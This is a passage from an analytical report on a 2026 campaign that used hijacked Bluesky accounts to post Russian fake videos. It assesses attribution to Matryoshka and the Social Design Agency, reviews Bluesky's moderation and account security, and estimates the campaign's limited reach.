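The content of the posts is consistent with Matryoshka's work. The hijacked accounts posted fake news reports against Ukraine and France, two of Matryoshka's usual targets, and began posting about Armenia while Matryoshka was publishing dozens of fakes a week about it. The closest match is the video on Pamela Wood's account, which resembles Matryoshka's fake New York Post story about the attempt on Donald Trump's life. If the two videos are the same, an unrelated group would have had to find the video and post it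 from a stolen account within three days of the shooting.

The old, dormant accounts that Bluesky described also sound much like the X accounts that Alethea, an American company that detects online threats, connected with Matryoshka in its 2024 report *Stormkiller*. Alethea examined 77 of these accounts and suspected that as many as 56 were hijacked. Many had stopped posting in 2013 or 2014 and resumed in 2024, often in a different language, such as switching from Turkish or Portuguese to English posts about American politics.

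Matryoshka usually tags newsrooms and fact-checkers or asks them to investigate its fakes, but neither the Times nor AFP mentions that the hijacked accounts did so. The accounts may have done it, and the reporters may not have thought it worth including. Or the operators may have decided that a post from a respected person didn't need the extra publicity, or that tagging 16 newsrooms would get the account suspended sooner.

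Other Russian operations fit the campaign less well than Matryoshka does. Doppelgänger's accounts on Bluesky replied to strangers with unrelated short messages and cartoons, according to heise online. Storm-1516 also targets France and Armenia, but since 2025 it has usually set up a throwaway website for each false story. Someone could have imitated Matryoshka, but they would have needed hundreds of stolen accounts and several weeks of work, and it's hard to see why they would do that to spread someone else's propaganda.

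Other sources give the attribution to Matryoshka less support than they appear to. Joseph Bodnar of ISD discussed the hijackings with AFP as Matryoshka's work, but his published comments don't show that he checked the accounts himself. Bluesky's safety team wrote that "these actors" had used hijacked accounts elsewhere for years, which is true of Matryoshka but also of other groups.

The posts as a whole very likely came from Matryoshka, but it is less certain that every individual account did. Criminals often hijack social media accounts, and a list of a couple of hundred could easily include a few that someone else took over. Such mistakes would change the estimate of the campaign's size but not the conclusion about who ran it.

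### Does the SDA run Matryoshka?

Researchers disagree about who ran the campaign more than the news coverage suggests. According to the Times and AFP, Clemson identifies the SDA as the company behind the campaign and considers the campaign part of the Matryoshka operation. Clemson may have private evidence for this, but the abstract of the March 2026 report by Fecher and colleagues does not mention the SDA.

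Alethea, sometimes cited as support for the same connection, reached a more limited conclusion. It had moderate confidence that its 77 accounts belonged to Matryoshka, but that assessment did not extend to the SDA. It noted that others had associated Matryoshka with Doppelgänger and attributed Doppelgänger to the SDA. Alethea called the exact relationship between the Russian groups unclear and concluded only that they share content and tactics.

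"Moderate confidence" can mean only about even odds. In a comparison of confidence scales by Smith and colleagues, it corresponds to between 40% and 59%. Alethea doesn't define the term and may have meant something stronger.

EU DisinfoLab's page on these operations is inconsistent about how they are connected. It calls Matryoshka a "side-operation" of the wider Doppelgänger campaign, describes Overload as a continuation of Matryoshka, and names Struktura and the SDA as the companies running the operation. But further down, EU DisinfoLab says that questions about the operational ties between Doppelgänger and Matryoshka are still unresolved, and warns that "no verifiable elements suggest all these efforts are centrally coordinated". The inconsistency is probably there because the page collects findings from many reports over several years. The warning addresses coordination more directly than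 the "side-operation" label does.

VIGINUM was more cautious than Clemson. It concluded in a June 2024 report that Matryoshka met the French criteria for foreign digital interference. Under those criteria, a campaign must artificially and deliberately spread clearly false or misleading content, involve a foreign actor directly or indirectly, and threaten the country's fundamental interests. The agency found the foreign actor by tracing the fakes to Russian-language Telegram channels, which had published nearly all of them before they appeared on X.

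Three of these channels often published the same text with the same fake, under headings such as "from a subscriber". The channels seemed to have different administrators and editorial lines, so VIGINUM suspected that outsiders had made the material and arranged for the channels to post it, possibly for money. But it had no technical evidence connecting Matryoshka with whoever had made the fakes. VIGINUM had confirmed a year earlier that the SDA and Struktura were behind Doppelgänger, so it was apparently willing to support such an attribution when it thought the evidence was good enough.

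French rules also limit what VIGINUM concludes. In a separate document, VIGINUM explains that finding a foreign actor's involvement is different from attributing a campaign to whoever commissioned it, and that other parts of the government handle attribution. Its silence about the Kremlin's role is therefore not a sign of doubt. Its statement about the missing technical evidence is more informative, although it is more than two years old.

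ISD was still careful about attribution in September 2026. Maristany de las Casas calls Matryoshka "aligned with the Kremlin", refers to experts' suspicions that the Kremlin is behind it, and doesn't name the SDA. He urges the German intelligence services to begin formally attributing the operation, as Germany had done for Storm-1516 after fake videos of manipulated ballots appeared before the 2025 federal election. His request suggests that ISD didn't consider the matter settled.

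Clues such as the Russian abbreviation "SvDP" and the posts' weekday schedule suggest that the people behind the campaign speak Russian and have regular jobs, but they could work for any Russian contractor.

### The case for and against the SDA

The best evidence of the SDA's involvement comes from its own documents. According to The Insider, these included instructions for making fake Western news videos as early as 2022, the year before Matryoshka appeared. Such videos are Matryoshka's main product, and the SDA had the writers, translators and video makers to produce them in quantity. The assignment about the Olympics also fits, since by June 2024 Matryoshka had spread stories about bedbugs and was using the CIA's logo to warn of terrorism in Paris. But the Olympics were an obvious target for all Russian propaganda, because Russian athletes could not compete under their own flag.

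Alethea noticed another possible clue in videos that followed the US affidavit about Doppelgänger and the SDA, which appeared on 4 September 2024. By 10 September, the accounts Alethea was tracking were posting videos in which experts such as Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat supposedly blamed Ukraine for these operations. One video, which Higgins called fake, quoted him as calling Matryoshka itself a Ukrainian project. A network of at least 420 automated accounts helped spread the videos, reposting one of them at least 76 times in under a minute.

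The timing is weak evidence that the SDA ran the network. If it did, it had an obvious reason to react quickly to an affidavit about its own work, but the operators of a different Russian campaign might have reacted the same way because the affidavit made all of them look bad. Some of the fakes specifically defended Matryoshka, which CheckFirst, VIGINUM and Microsoft had all exposed by then.

Differences in method count slightly against the idea that one company runs both Matryoshka and Doppelgänger. Alethea did not see the accounts link to cloned news websites, which are Doppelgänger's main product. When both operations were active on Bluesky in January 2025, they used different kinds of accounts in different ways. These differences show that the operations are separate, but one company could still run both, since a firm with hundreds of people can have several teams.

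The more serious alternative is that another Kremlin contractor runs Matryoshka. The chat server that gnidaproject describes connected the SDA with people from the Internet Development Institute and ANO Dialog, two other organisations that produce or fund content for the Russian authorities. Britain says that ANO Dialog works on the Presidential Administration's orders and has coordinated plans with Russian intelligence to interfere in Armenian politics. Because several contractors serve the same officials, stories and even videos could easily pass between them.

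Inconsistent terminology also makes the SDA's role look more certain than it is. DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026) uses "Doppelgänger" and "Social Design Agency" as names for the same thing, while other researchers use "Doppelgänger" as a general term that includes Matryoshka. Someone who combines these two usages will conclude that the SDA runs Matryoshka without having looked at any evidence on whether it does.

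The SDA's files show that these categories don't always match how the work is organised in Moscow. According to Lyndell, the SDA's folder on "the work of the Doppelgänger group" contained reposts of a false story that Volodymyr Zelensky owned a yacht. But the English version had appeared on a website run by John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine living in Russia. According to gnidaproject, Dougan was a key contractor for Storm-1516 at the time. Either the SDA was involved in an operation that Western researchers treat as separate, or it was taking credit for someone else's work.

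This also limits what a future leak could prove. If a Matryoshka video turned up in one of the SDA's reports to the Kremlin, the firm might have collected it from the internet. A draft from before the video's publication, an assignment to make it, or an invoice from a seller of hijacked accounts would be much stronger evidence. Searching the leaked files for the word "Matryoshka" may not help, because Antibot4Navalny invented the name. Researchers would do better to search for details from the fakes, such as the names of the people whose voices the operators cloned.

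The SDA probably runs Matryoshka. The firm was planning the same kind of fakes before the operation began and has the staff to make them, and Clemson, which worked on the Bluesky posts directly, names it as the contractor. This remains uncertain because neither Clemson nor anyone else has published evidence that connects the firm to Matryoshka.

### Does the SDA work for the Kremlin?

There is little doubt that the SDA works for the Kremlin. The UK government says that the Kremlin has "tasked and funded" the SDA to run interference operations, and the leaked chats and correspondence show officials of the Presidential Administration supervising it. The EU and the US have also sanctioned the firm. These sources are not fully independent, because allied governments share intelligence and some have read the same leaks, but they include different kinds of evidence collected over several years.

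To sanction someone, the British government needs only "reasonable grounds to suspect" their involvement in activities such as destabilising Ukraine, which is far below the standard for a criminal conviction. The sanctions entries for the SDA's analyst and commenters give their jobs but not which posts they wrote or which operation they worked on. The entries therefore support the claim that the SDA works against Ukraine, but they don't connect anyone with Matryoshka or Bluesky.

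Smith and colleagues adapt a scale by the cybersecurity scholar Jason Healey to describe how deeply a government is involved in an operation. At the lower end, the government ignores or encourages the operation. In the middle, it gives some support or coordinates the people running the operation. At the upper end, it orders the operation or carries it out with its own staff. The difference matters because another government may respond to informal support with a diplomatic protest and to direct control with sanctions.

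The SDA's work in general belongs near the upper end, as something the state orders from a contractor. The SDA has received money and assignments, and an official of the Presidential Administration felt entitled to ask its managers whether they were spies. The evidence is weaker for the Bluesky campaign. Nobody has published an order to hijack accounts or a report telling the Kremlin it had been done. A contractor with a general instruction to weaken support for Ukraine may choose its own methods, and a manager who wanted something new to show the client could have suggested using stolen accounts.

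The Armenian part of the campaign is the part most closely linked to a known order. Britain believes that Russia's Presidential Administration "almost certainly" ordered the SDA's plans to set up pro-Russian organisations in Armenia and help bring pro-Russian politicians to power. The hijacked accounts were attacking the Armenian government in the same weeks. But the plans Britain describes were for political work inside Armenia, and posting fake videos on American professors' Bluesky accounts doesn't fit them well. The plans are better evidence that the SDA was working on Armenia at the time than that the Presidential Administration ordered the posts.

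An example with invented numbers shows how uncertainty about the SDA affects the attribution. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that the posts came from Matryoshka, 75% sure that the SDA runs Matryoshka, and 98% sure that the SDA works for the Kremlin. The chance that all three are true is about 70%. The chance that the Kremlin was behind the campaign is higher, because if another company runs Matryoshka, that company probably works for the Kremlin too. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance that the Kremlin was behind the campaign is about 89%.

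Attributing the campaign to the Kremlin is more likely to be right than attributing it to the SDA. The Russian government has used several contractors with the same aims, and most of the evidence about Matryoshka would fit any of them.

### What has Clemson not published?

Neither Clemson nor the dTeam appears to have published a technical report on the hijackings. By June 2026, Clemson's Media Forensics Hub had listed three research reports for the year, on an Iranian operation, a Chinese operation and Storm-1516's activity in Hungary. The newest report on its separate list of student work was the one about Matryoshka's impersonation accounts. That report came out more than a year after the events it covers, so a report on the hijackings could still follow.

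The Media Forensics Hub has good reasons to be careful. A list of hijacked accounts would expose many people who did nothing wrong, some of whom may not know they were hijacked. Explaining exactly how the researchers recognised the posts would also help the operators avoid detection next time. But the hub could publish much of its evidence without naming victims, and it has explained its reasoning in earlier cases. In *Writers of the Storm*, from October 2024, its students set out three kinds of evidence connecting Storm-1516 with the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation, and argued that the two were too closely linked for coincidence.

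Clemson's attribution is more credible because its hub was the first to publicly identify Storm-1516, in December 2023, and its researchers had direct access to many of the Bluesky posts while they were online. AFP also saw the list of compromised accounts, according to Arab News. But a list could confirm the hijackings without identifying who was responsible, and AFP doesn't report separately checking the link to the SDA.

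Without a report, outsiders can't check whether the videos on the hijacked accounts were the same ones Matryoshka had posted on X. That comparison would be the simplest and probably the strongest test of where the posts came from. Outsiders also can't see whether the same accounts posted at the same times, how the researchers ruled out ordinary criminal hijackings, or how many of the listed accounts they are unsure about.

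Nobody outside the research group can tell whether Clemson found new evidence against the SDA or relied on the older view that Matryoshka belongs to Doppelgänger. If it found something new, such as a technical trace or a document, the attribution may be much stronger than it looks. Otherwise, its statement adds little to earlier work by Alethea and EU DisinfoLab, which left the relationship between Matryoshka and Doppelgänger open. Clemson could clear this up by briefly describing its sources and how confident it is in each part of the attribution.

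## What did Bluesky do, and how well did it work?

Bluesky could act against the campaign without knowing who was behind it. It deleted posts, suspended accounts until their owners came forward, and later advised users on how to protect their accounts. It seems to have been fairly quick to remove most of the posts it found, but the operators kept getting into more accounts for weeks.

### Finding and removing the posts

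Bluesky has not explained how it found the posts, but during 2025 it hired an analyst to investigate influence operations, expanded its internal monitoring, and worked with independent researchers and public bodies on suspected campaigns. Clemson and the dTeam may have told Bluesky which accounts they were tracking, but neither has said so publicly.

The campaign's posts were a tiny share of what people upload to Bluesky. Users published about half a million posts with pictures or videos a day in 2025. If Bluesky removed 2,000 of the campaign's posts over six weeks, it removed just under 50 a day, or roughly one in every 10,000 posts with pictures or videos. An outside company, Hive, checks every picture and video on Bluesky, but it looks for things like nudity, gore and self-harm, and a fake news report about French police contains none of these. Once moderators had identified one fake,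 they could presumably search for copies of it on other accounts. They could also check whether one computer was logging into many unrelated accounts, which outsiders can't do.

Arab News reported that Bluesky removed many of the posts or suspended the accounts until their owners came forward. Deleting a post leaves the intruder with a working password, so they can post another fake. Suspending the account prevents this, and the owner has to reset it before using it again.

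Bluesky's safety team published its statement on 27 May, six days after the Times article and 29 days after the suspension of Pamela Wood's account. It blamed leaked passwords and advised people to use a different password for every service, keep them in a password manager and turn on two-factor authentication. The advice was good, but Bluesky said most of the hijacked accounts were dormant, and people who had stopped using the app were unlikely to see a post there. An email to every dormant user would have reached more of them. Bluesky doesn't appear to have said whether it sent one.

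### How fast and how thorough was the removal?

Bluesky says it removed most of the posts within hours. Wood's case is compatible with this, because Bluesky suspended her account within three days of the shooting the fake was about. But Ben Gilbert's video was still up when the Times contacted him.

Bluesky's claim about "most" posts can be true even though it missed one video, but the claim can cover only posts that Bluesky found. Any posts it overlooked would not count as slow removals in its figures, because it never removed them. Clemson could check for overlooked posts by comparing the couple of hundred accounts that Darren Linvill tracked with the ones Bluesky acted on.

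Bluesky had a better record than X with Matryoshka's earlier fakes. About 80% of the posts in ISD's sample from early 2025 were still on X, while ISD found a few months later that Bluesky had removed over 90% of the operation's posts. X had probably removed somewhat more than a fifth, because ISD could not record posts that X had deleted before its analysts found them, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Bluesky had also suspended 65% of the fake accounts in CheckFirst's 2025 report. That figure is not directly comparable with ISD's because it counts accounts, and a network that suspends the busiest accounts first can remove far more than 65% of the posts.

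All of these results are about accounts the operators had opened themselves. They show that Bluesky was willing to act against Matryoshka and able to recognise its work, which must have helped in 2026. But we can't tell from them how well Bluesky could find the same videos on real people's accounts.

Fast removal also did little to stop the campaign. New waves kept coming until at least mid-May, according to The Star, so the operators evidently still had accounts to post from after Bluesky started deleting their posts. An operator with a long list of working passwords loses little when one account disappears. To end the campaign, Bluesky would have had to make the passwords useless or wait until the operators ran out of them or lost interest.

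### What do the removal figures count?

News reports about the campaign mention several large numbers, and none of them is the number of hijacked accounts.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to a couple of thousand | Posts that Bluesky removed in this campaign | April to about 21 May 2026 |
| 3,619 | Accounts that Bluesky removed over suspected influence operations | 2025 |
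| 4,907 | Accounts that Bluesky removed over "state-backed influence activity" of every kind | January to late May 2026 |
| 8,526 | The same kind of accounts | May 2025 to late May 2026 |

The first figure is rough. The Independent rephrased it as "as many as 2,000 posts", which sounds more exact than the Times's wording.

The largest figure, 8,526, is the sum of the two above it (3,619 + 4,907), not a separate count. The 3,619 removals are supposed to cover all of 2025, but the total only starts in May of that year. The most likely explanation is that Bluesky didn't begin counting such removals until May. That would fit its statement to AFP that the pace in 2026 was roughly double that of the year before. The 2026 removals come to about 1,000 a month, roughly double the 2025 rate if that count began in May (about 450 a month), but about triple if it covered the whole year (about 300 a month).

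If so, the total leaves out the accounts that disappeared in January 2025, when Alliance4Europe was watching the first suspected Doppelgänger accounts on Bluesky. Bluesky acknowledges that its 2025 figure is probably too low anyway, because its ordinary spam controls may have removed other accounts that no one linked to an influence operation.

The 4,907 accounts may include some hijacked ones, but Bluesky has not said how many. They also include fake accounts, and some may be unrelated to Russia, since a minority of the 2025 removals involved other suspected state campaigns. It isn't clear whether Bluesky counts a hijacked account as "removed" if the owner later gets it back. If moderators deleted only the post, the account presumably doesn't count.

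Bluesky was building its ability to detect such operations throughout 2025, so it would probably have found more accounts in 2026 even if the number of operations had stayed the same. The faster pace therefore does not prove that states became twice as active on the platform.

### Why is it hard to moderate a hijacked account?

Hijacked accounts lack the usual signs of a fake, and Bluesky's penalties are also poorly suited to them. The company immediately and permanently removes accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour because it assumes that whoever runs them is acting in bad faith. Permanently removing a hijacked account punishes the victim, while the intruder can hijack another.

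Bluesky's usual temporary suspensions, which are meant to give angry people time to cool down, don't solve the problem either. Bluesky issued 13,192 of them in 2025, and 98% lasted 24 or 72 hours. An intruder can wait for the suspension to end and log in again with the same password, so it made sense to suspend the hijacked accounts until their owners reset them.

Suspension locks an active user like Wood out of a professional account for a while, but a dormant user may well lose access permanently. Someone who registered with a university address and has since changed jobs may never see the suspension notice, or may be unable to receive the password reset email. But leaving such an account open would be worse if the intruder still had the password.

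Moderators can also mistake a sincere post for a hijacking. If an academic believes a fake video about Ukraine and shares it, the post looks much like one from a stolen account. Login records might show the difference, but a moderator who sees only the post can't tell, and may suspend a user who was fooled by the video.

Shared blocklists, which many Bluesky users subscribe to, are unlikely to help much against hijacked accounts. A study presented at The ACM Web Conference 2026 found that community blocking affects the visibility of more than 90% of Bluesky's content. But the blocked accounts tend to be among the most active, popular and toxic, according to Queen Mary University of London, where two of the study's authors work. A neglected account that posts about natural resources a few times a year is unlikely to be on a blocklist. If someone adds it after the hijacking, it may stay there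 long after the owner recovers the account.

### What did Bluesky tell the owners?

The owners who spoke to reporters had learned very little from Bluesky. Wood got only a vague suggestion of a hack, and Gilbert seems to have heard nothing before the Times contacted him. Jake Tucker got his account back "somehow", so Bluesky may not have explained the recovery process well.

These are only three people, and others may have received better explanations. Bluesky may also have been brief because its moderators didn't know much when they suspended Wood's account, or because they didn't want to reveal how they were detecting the operation.

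But the owner of a hijacked account needs to know what the intruder posted, when, and whether the login used the correct password, and sharing this would reveal little to the operators. An owner who doesn't know that the intruder had the correct password may change it only on Bluesky, leaving their email and any other account with the same password open to the intruder.

Journalists have another reason to want an explanation, because anyone who logs in to Bluesky with the owner's password can presumably read the account's private messages. There is no evidence that the operators did, and they had no need to if they only wanted to post videos. Still, a reporter who has exchanged messages with a confidential source would want to know how long the intruder had access.

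### Did account security change?

The main protection that Bluesky recommended, two-factor authentication, was already two years old. By default, Bluesky emails a short login code to the same address that receives password-reset messages, so an intruder who can read the owner's email can get past both. People who reuse passwords may well have used the same one for their email. Freedom of the Press Foundation pointed out the weakness of emailed codes in 2024 but still considered them better than nothing. It advised journalists to protect the email account itself with an authenticator app or a security key, a small device that the user connects when logging in.

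In its *2024 Protocol Roadmap*, Bluesky described the emailed code as a basic form of protection and said it hoped to support security keys, authenticator apps and passkeys, which replace the typed password with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device. Its *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* still listed additional methods only as a plan, without giving a date for them. Bluesky published that roadmap on 24 March, shortly before the first known hijackings, so the plan was not a response to them.

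It is unclear whether any of these methods have become available since. There is also no public sign that Bluesky made two-factor authentication compulsory or added other login checks in response to the campaign. It may have done so without announcing it, since a company has little reason to tell intruders which logins it considers suspicious.

Dormant users won't turn on an optional protection, but Bluesky could require an emailed code whenever someone logs into an account that has been silent for a year. This would have blocked most intruders who had only a leaked password, but it would also lock out returning users who had lost access to their old email address. Bluesky could also check passwords against known leaks at login, as some other services do, and require a new one if it finds a match.

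Bluesky could, without identifying anyone, publish how many of the hijacked accounts had two-factor authentication turned on. If none did, that would support both the leaked-password explanation and Bluesky's advice. If several did, the intruders must have had access to the owners' email or found another way in.

### Did the hijackings continue after May 2026?

There appear to be no public reports of new hijackings on Bluesky after May 2026. Matryoshka kept posting there over the summer, but The Insider and DW, which reported on those posts, did not mention hijacked accounts.

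The operators may have stopped because Bluesky got better at blocking their logins, they ran out of passwords, or the results weren't worth the effort. They may also have continued on a smaller scale without anyone noticing. The press learned of the first hijackings through Clemson and the dTeam, and would probably need similar help to learn of later ones. Later hijackings would also be less newsworthy than the first.

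Bluesky published its last transparency report in January, so the next one may appear in early 2027. Separate monthly figures for hijacked accounts would largely settle how well Bluesky's response worked.

### What can Bluesky control on the AT Protocol?

The AT Protocol divides a social network into parts that different organisations can run, whereas one company runs all of X. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2024) describes these parts and who operated them. The last column of the table applies that description to a hijacked or fake account.

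| Part | What it does | Who ran it in 2024 | What Bluesky can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting server | Stores accounts and their posts | Bluesky by default, but anyone can run one | Suspend accounts and reset passwords, but only on its own servers |
| Relay | Collects posts from all known servers into one public stream | Bluesky ran the main one | Limit what it collects from a server |
| AppView | Prepares the stream for apps to display | Bluesky ran the only one for its network | Hide an account or post, wherever its server is |
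| Labeler | Attaches labels such as "spam", which apps use to hide posts or show warnings | Bluesky and dozens of others | Label anything, though users can also follow other labelers |

Most of the hijacked accounts were probably on Bluesky's own servers, because Bluesky hosts more accounts than anyone else and new accounts go there by default. Bluesky had nearly the same powers over those accounts as X would have. It could see the logins, lock the accounts and contact their owners. The AT Protocol is therefore a poor excuse for any weakness in how Bluesky handled the hijackings.

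Bluesky could have done less if the intruders had taken over accounts on independent servers. It could still have hidden the fake posts from people using its app, but only the servers' operators could have checked the logins or reset the passwords. Some operators are volunteers who may not have anyone on duty at night.

Even when Bluesky deletes a post from its own servers, it can't recall every copy, because anyone can subscribe to the relay's stream and record the posts. Someone who recorded the stream in April and May 2026 could still have the text and exact time of each fake post, though not necessarily the video. This helps researchers, because the evidence can survive Bluesky's clean-up.

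Commentators disagree about whether power over the network is too dispersed or too concentrated. Bondi's *Il nuovo fronte della propaganda passa anche dai social* (2026), an article about Russian posts that spread between Mastodon and Bluesky, argues that decentralisation makes rapid and uniform action harder. FediDay's *Safety as Public Infrastructure* (2026), a session at a September 2026 conference in Berlin, raised the concern that critical moderation functions on the AT Protocol still depend on one American company. AT Protocol's *Moderation in Spaces* describes moderation as "composable and layered", meaning that different groups can add their own rules and labels on top of each other.

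Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different cases. The hijackings mostly tested how well Bluesky looked after accounts on its own servers. Another Russian network has since begun to test independent servers.

### Portal Kombat and the independent servers

On 5 December 2026, IFTAS warned people who run AT Protocol servers that Portal Kombat had been registering accounts on their servers since November. IFTAS believes the network is trying to feed its posts to AI models. Nothing connects it with the hijackings.

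Portal Kombat avoids attention by working slowly. According to IFTAS, a server's operator will see only a handful of new accounts a day, too few to trigger the automatic limits on mass registration. Bluesky has a similar safeguard, a limit on the number of accounts per server, which it kept when it stopped requiring independent servers to register before its relay would collect their posts. The limit works against someone who opens 10,000 accounts on one server in a night, but not against someone who opens five a day on each of many servers.

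The network had already used this approach on Mastodon. IFTAS had observed 571 suspected accounts there by late October 2025, more than 1,400 by mid-January and 2,500 by mid-April 2026. In January, IFTAS stopped reporting them one by one because the work took too long. Some server operators refused to remove the accounts or never replied. At one point, IFTAS estimated that roughly 40% of the known accounts were still online, and that only about 5% of servers had blocked the unmanaged servers where the accounts were concentrated. IFTAS told a reader that a decentralised system would react "not very well" to such an attack.

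Bluesky is in a somewhat better position than Mastodon, because hiding an account in its AppView hides it from everyone who uses the Bluesky app. But this may not matter much to Portal Kombat. If the posts are meant for AI models, they only have to stay where a program can collect them, and a post that Bluesky has hidden can remain on its original server.

Server operators therefore have to do much of the work. IFTAS advises them to reject disposable email addresses, add a CAPTCHA, and require invitations or close registration if nobody is monitoring the server. It is also trying to contact affected operators directly. None of this would have stopped the hijackings, because the stolen accounts had been registered long before anyone misused them.

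The advisory gives no total for the new accounts, and IFTAS had not yet automated its tracking on the AT Protocol. IFTAS has considered extending its list of abandoned Mastodon servers to include AT Protocol servers that fail to deal with abuse. Other operators could use such a list to decide which servers to cut off, although cutting one off would also affect any ordinary users who still had accounts there.

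## Did the campaign reach or influence anyone?

Very few people seem to have seen the posts from the hijacked accounts, and nobody has published evidence that the posts changed anyone's mind. Arab News reported that Bluesky's safety team said the posts "averaged 50 views" before removal. Bluesky had removed at most a couple of thousand posts by 21 May, so those posts got at most about 100,000 views in total (2,000 × 50).

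### How reliable is the estimate?

The number of posts is uncertain. The Star gives it as "as many as a couple of thousand", and if there were only 1,000, the total would fall to 50,000 views. The total could also be higher, because Bluesky's average presumably covers only the posts it found, and any it missed had more time to attract views. But if Bluesky missed as many posts as it removed, and each missed post got 250 views, the total would still be only 600,000.

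The average comes from Bluesky, which has an interest in a low figure, and no outsider has checked it. It is still plausible, because ISD found that Matryoshka's posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like each in the second quarter of 2025, and it saw no bots there. On X, bots helped a single post in the German campaign reach 110,200 views, more than the hijacked accounts seem to have received in total.

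Bluesky didn't explain what it counts as a view. On many networks, a post counts as viewed if it appears on someone's screen, even if they never play the video, and one person can produce several views. Some of the 50 views probably came from the researchers and moderators who were tracking the posts.

An average can also hide large differences between posts. Renée DiResta, who used to study influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, gives an example from Twitter in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. Of the 705,864 tweets by six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterms, 84% got no likes, while the most successful drew 31,303 reactions. If the Bluesky posts were similarly uneven, the typical post had far fewer than 50 views and a handful had hundreds or thousands. Bluesky could show whether they were by publishing the median and the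 maximum.

The estimate leaves out anyone who saw the posts outside Bluesky. Russian news outlets cite Matryoshka's fakes as if they came from the West, and those outlets' audience could easily be larger than 100,000. Neither the Times nor AFP gives an example of a Russian outlet citing a post from a hijacked account, so this part of the campaign's reach is unknown.

It is also unclear whether hijacking real accounts helped. Nobody has published view counts for the 2025 impersonation accounts, and Bluesky gave no figure for likes on the hijacked ones. Fifty views may be typical for any post from an account whose owner left a year ago and whose followers have mostly left too.

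### The USAID video

Matryoshka's one large success on record came on X, more than a year before the hijackings. In early February 2025, a fake video report with the logo of E! News, an American entertainment outlet, claimed that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine and make Volodymyr Zelensky popular. It listed a payment for each, including $20 million to Angelina Jolie and $4 million to Ben Stiller. According to ISD, the video got over 4.2 million views, about 42 times the estimate for the whole Bluesky campaign.

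According to Atkinson's *False claims USAID paid celebs to visit Ukraine* (2025), the claim first circulated in Russian Telegram channels and on the pro-Kremlin sites Pravda and Tsargrad. Then, on 5 February, an anonymous right-wing X account with more than 700,000 followers posted the video. ISD calls it a well-known conspiracy account. Elon Musk, who had 220 million followers, reposted the video, and Donald Trump Jr. later did too, according to Meduza's *Elon Musk and Trump Jr. repost fake E! News video about USAID* (2025).

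Nearly all of this audience came through real people with large followings rather than the operators' own accounts, and as far as anyone knows, those people had no connection to the operation. The 2026 hijackers also had real accounts, but they had to rely on the followers of economists and local reporters, and nobody with a large following seems to have shared their posts.

The timing also favoured the video. Trump had frozen foreign aid on 20 January, Musk had called USAID a "criminal organisation", and the administration planned to cut the agency's staff from 10,000 to fewer than 300, as DW reported. People who already thought USAID wasted money had a reason to share a story about it paying film stars millions.

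The video probably had little effect on policy, because the government had begun dismantling USAID before Musk saw it, and Musk already supported this. At most, the video gave his followers another reason to approve and linked the agency's supposed waste to Ukraine, which is what the operators wanted.

E! News said it had not made the video. Stiller said he had paid for his own trip, and X users attached a correction to the post. But Meduza had already counted 3.8 million views on 6 February, about 90% of ISD's later total, so most of the audience had seen the video within roughly a day. The post was still on X three months later.

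### Do they only have to get lucky?

Darren Linvill of Clemson told the Times that the operators "just have to get lucky a couple of times" for the effort to be worth it. Joseph Bodnar of ISD had made a similar argument a year earlier, calling one success in 100 videos "a win" (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025, *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID*). The argument depends on how often a fake succeeds and what a success is worth to the operators.

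ISD's sample from early 2025 contained 135 items, and only the USAID video drew much attention from real users. That is a rate of 0.7%, but we can infer very little about the odds from a single success. If one fake in 5,000 drew that much attention on average, a sample of 135 would include at least one success about one time in 40. A sample would contain no more than one success about equally often if the rate were one in 25. The data are therefore compatible with any rate between these two, which differ by a factor of 200.

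The true share of fakes that reached a wide audience is probably below 0.7%, because ISD could hardly have overlooked a video that Musk had shared but may well have missed some that nobody watched. If the USAID video was the only one to do so among the 587 fakes CheckFirst recorded from September 2024 to May 2025, the rate was 0.17%. ISD found no notable organic engagement in the following quarter, and little sign of any among the 269 posts about the 2026 German elections.

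The Bluesky campaign also suggests a lower rate. If each of its 2,000 posts had a 0.7% chance of breaking through, we would expect about 15 successes, and the chance of none would be less than one in a million. Yet the average number of views on Bluesky was too low for even one video to have reached millions. One possible reason is that many of the posts were copies of the same few videos, which would tend to succeed or fail together. The posts also had less chance to spread because Bluesky is a smaller network and most of them stayed up for only a few hours.

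Linvill doesn't think a fake's spread is all luck. He told Oremus and Jiménez that the operators had first spread the USAID video through pro-Russian influencers with real followers. The operators can improve their odds by giving a fake to people who will pass it on, and taking over a respected journalist's account looks like another attempt to do this.

AI makes each attempt cheaper. An operator who can make ten times as many videos for the same money can accept a much lower chance of success for each one. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had started using AI. The site could publish more without becoming less credible to readers, according to Oremus and Jiménez. Linvill co-wrote the study.

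It is harder to say whether a breakthrough is worth the cost, because nobody has published what the hijackings cost or what the Kremlin hoped to get from them. If the aim is millions of views, the USAID video succeeded, and Linvill is right that one or two videos like it would make up for many failures. But even that video may have achieved very little if the aim is to reduce support for Ukraine.

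### Do such operations change opinions?

Earlier research gives little reason to expect that a campaign this small had a noticeable effect. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, reached millions of Twitter users before the US presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023) found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting. It also found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures.

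According to the study, this is unsurprising because ordinary election campaigns have minimal effects on how people vote, even when their messages are well targeted, and because users see far more political posts from other sources than from foreign accounts. Both points apply even more strongly to a Bluesky video that someone scrolled past once.

Doppelgänger has had no clear effect on voting either. The NATO Association of Canada notes that the EU's diplomatic service examined 657 articles on 20 fake news sites around the 2024 European elections but could not connect them to a change in how people voted. So many things influence votes that this method would miss a small effect.

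However, *A Framework for Information Disorder* (2025), a literature review, calls the results on elections mixed and cites a study of Germany's 2017 election that linked exposure to disinformation with votes for the far-right AfD. Cause and effect are difficult to separate in such a study, because people already moving towards the AfD are more likely to see and believe stories that favour it.

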